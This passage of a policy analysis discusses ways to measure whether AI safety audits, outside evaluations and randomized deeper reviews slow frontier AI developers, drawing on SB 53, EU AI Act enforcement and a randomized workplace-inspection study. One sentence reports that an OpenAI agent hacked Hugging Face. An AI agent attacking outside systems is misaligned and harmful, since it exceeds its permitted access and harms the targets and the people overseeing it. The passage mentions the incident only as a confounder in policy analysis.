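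Audits will also require more change at some companies than at others. Anthropic has already let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Amodei notes, so a compulsory audit may add little there. If audits slow development, they should slow companies that had no outside scrutiny before more than those that did. This comparison requires a record of each company's outside testing before 2028.

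A launch delayed in only one market offers a different comparison. Suppose a company releases a model in the United States in March but waits until June in the EU to finish tests that EU law requires. The model, staff and chips are the same in both places, so any difference in sales growth between March and June would help measure the revenue lost by waiting. It would provide almost no evidence about the company's capability lead. An analyst would also need to know that safety tests caused the delay, since privacy or copyright rules can hold up a European launch too.

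### Using an outside push

An instrumental variable is an outside influence that changes safety effort and affects the lead only through that change. Chip controls violate this condition, called the exclusion restriction. The analyst divides the resulting change in the lead by the resulting change in safety effort. The instrument must have a real effect on safety effort and be unrelated to anything else that determines the lead, such as talent. It also shouldn't make some developers more careful and others less careful, or the average may describe neither group.

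A small violation can cause a large error:

estimate = true effect + (direct effect of the push on the lead / change in safety effort)

Suppose each unit of safety effort lowers a developer's lead by 1 point. A new law adds half a unit, but it also requires copyright paperwork that lowers the lead by 0.25 points. A study that attributes the whole drop to safety effort would estimate the effect of one unit as −1 − (0.25 / 0.5) = −1.5 points. If the law adds only a tenth of a unit because the company was already careful, the estimate becomes −1 − (0.25 / 0.1) = −3.5. The leading companies had safety policies before SB 53, so the larger error is a serious risk for any study that uses that law to estimate the effect of safety effort.

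The start of EU enforcement on August 2, 2026 has this problem. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, so the threat could well increase safety effort. But on the same day, the EU also began enforcing rules on copyright policies and training-data summaries, and new duties to label AI-generated content took effect, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026). Complying with these rules takes staff time without making a model less likely to cause a catastrophe.

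The EU AI Act's enforcement powers took effect days after news that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). OpenAI's pause that August was partly a response to the attack, so it is poor evidence of the law's effect.

The availability of outside evaluators is a more promising instrument. Few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous skills, so a developer may get less testing than it wanted if they are busy. An evaluator's availability in a given week could depend on illness or an unrelated project that overran, so two similar models might get different amounts of testing almost by accident.

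An evaluator's availability works as a natural experiment only if it is accidental. If the evaluator is busy because a rival is about to release a strong model, that release will reduce the developer's lead whether or not the developer's model is tested. Evaluators may also give priority to the most capable models, which would make testing appear to help a developer's lead. And an evaluator that finds ordinary bugs along with dangers could improve the product directly.

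California is trying to increase the supply of evaluators. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 creates state-approved verifiers that developers may choose to use, with approval criteria due by May 1, 2027, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. More evaluators would probably help smaller developers most, since the largest can already get outside testing. But if the new firms recruit engineers from AI developers, they will also leave fewer engineers for capability research, which affects leads independently of safety effort.

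### What random workplace inspections showed

A lottery solves the hardest part of the problem, because a random draw can't depend on a company's prospects. The closest precedent is in workplace safety. Inspectors often visit sites after an accident or complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous to begin with. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparing inspected and uninspected sites without random assignment can therefore be highly inaccurate, even with matching or statistical controls.

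California's workplace safety agency also randomly chose some sites in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar sites that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected sites relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The published 95% confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs.

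The study also addressed an argument much like the one about AI, that safety rules make companies less competitive. Levine and his colleagues found no evidence of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or survival. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that inspections did "no discernible damage" to employers' ability to stay in business. The study could still have missed a small effect. If 5% of firms normally closed over the period, for example, a rise to 7% could easily go undetected in groups of about 400.

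The study was also an imperfect experiment. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the evidence, explains that the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample. They built the comparison group afterwards by matching on industry, region and other features, and some firms in it may have been selected but never inspected. The department therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate", though it was reassured that the two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which covered single-site firms from 1996 to 2006. An AI regulator could avoid this weakness by saving the full list of eligible developers or models before each draw.

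The results don't transfer easily to AI developers. Most of these firms were not racing one another for first place, and few could lose their position because of a week's distraction. An inspection was also brief, while deep testing of an AI model can take weeks and delay its release. The design is more useful to AI researchers than the finding of no detected harm.

### Drawing lots for audits

Illinois could apply the design when its audits begin in 2028. Every large developer would still get an annual audit, but the state would draw lots for the order. With six developers, three might have their audits in the first half of the year and three in the second. At midyear, an analyst would compare the two groups' progress since January.

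The draw would have to be repeated for several years. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so even if audits had no effect, the three audited first would all finish behind the other three one time in 20. The comparison would also measure only the disruption from the audit itself, because developers audited later know their turn is coming and may already be preparing for it.

An audit can affect rivals that haven't had one, which complicates the comparison. If the first audit reports reveal a common flaw, other developers may stop to fix it, making the audited companies look less delayed than they were. A rival might instead rush out a model while its competitor is busy with auditors. Comparing each developer's progress with a forecast recorded before the draw would show whether the audited company slowed or its rival sped up.

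### Random depth of review inside one company

A single company could run a much larger experiment on its own model updates. It would first put each update through every test that the law and its own policy require. It would then randomly assign half of the updates that passed and showed no sign of new dangers to the standard review and half to a deeper one, perhaps with an extra week of attacks by human testers. It would record the planned release date before the assignment, and afterward the actual date, the staff time used, the model's scores and any later problems.

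Suppose release delays typically vary by 5 days (one standard deviation) and each group has 50 updates. The standard error of the difference is then:

5 × √(2/50) = 1 day

The company would probably detect a three-day difference but could easily miss a one-day difference. At the frontier's usual pace of progress, a three-day delay to a major release equals about 0.1 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which is far too small to detect in a ranking of companies.

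Managers won't always follow the draw. They may cut a deep review short before an important launch, or order one for an update that worries them. The analyst should therefore compare updates by the review they were assigned, not the one they got. If 80% of the updates assigned to deep review get it, and so do 10% of the others, the draw raises the share that get a deep review by 70 percentage points. A 2.1-day difference in delay between the groups then implies that a deep review adds 2.1 / 0.7 = 3 days. The draw is a good instrument because it is random and should affect the delay only through the review.

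The groups can still interfere with each other if they share reviewers. Suppose a deep review delays the update under review by 3 days and keeps a standard update waiting an extra day. The measured difference is then 2 days, which understates the 3-day delay. Using only one depth of review each week, with a gap between weeks to clear the queue, would reduce this error but leave fewer independent comparisons.

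Like other comparisons within one company, this experiment would not count any researchers or customers the company attracts through a reputation for deep review. Results from small updates may also not apply well to a new frontier model, which has longer tests and more serious findings.

### Ethics and secrecy

A lightly tested model could harm people outside the company, who can't consent to the experiment, so randomly removing necessary safeguards would be indefensible. Random assignment should only add review beyond a sound minimum, and the company should stop the experiment if deeper reviews start finding dangers that standard ones miss. With this restriction, the study couldn't measure how much faster a company could go with almost no safety work.

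A lottery is easier to justify when experts are scarce. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, so it can't examine every model in depth at once. Selecting models at random for some of the extra examinations would be fair to developers and would create a comparison group without denying anyone a test the unit could have done.

Publishing the records would help attackers, who could see which updates got lighter reviews, and rivals, who could see planned release dates. Developers could instead give the records to a regulator or independent researcher who publishes only the estimates. SB 53 is a partial model because it lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents but requires them to describe what they removed and keep the full versions for five years. It doesn't give researchers a right to see those versions.

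### The missing records

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. That evidence is mainly about risks and how companies manage them. Spending and staffing are not among the ten subjects that SB 53 requires a safety framework to cover, or among the nine common elements that METR found in companies' policies.

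| Record needed for each developer | Closest public information |
|---|---|
| Safety spending by quarter | Total research and development spending, for companies listed in the US |
| Safety staff by quarter | Occasional announcements, such as Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees |
| Compute used for safety by quarter | Epoch AI's estimates of total compute for five developers, and OpenAI's estimate for its monitoring system |
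| Planned and actual release dates | Actual dates, and a few plans that companies revealed when they announced delays |
| Internal capability scores | Scores for released models |

Anthropic's stock-market listing improves the financial information but doesn't fill the main gap, because US accounting rules require a listed company to report what it spends on research and development but not how much of that goes to safety. A company that reported a separate figure would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. Some training makes a model both safer and more useful, so two developers could do identical work and report very different amounts. Regulators would need a common definition before anyone could compare the figures.

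Some of the other records already go to governments in confidence. Large developers regularly send the state of California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's AI Office can demand technical documents that cover a model's training process and computing resources. The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, from which researchers could at least learn which models were subject to the extra duties.

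Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are well placed to collect the rest. Amodei wants legislation to require them. So far their job has been to judge risk, but they can sometimes see the pace of research too. METR's review of Anthropic, for example, reported how much the company's development had sped up. Evaluators could log the planned release date and the model's internal scores before each major safety test, then log both again at release. The log has to begin before the first compulsory audits in 2028, because a company that has changed its plans can't reliably reconstruct when it would otherwise have launched.
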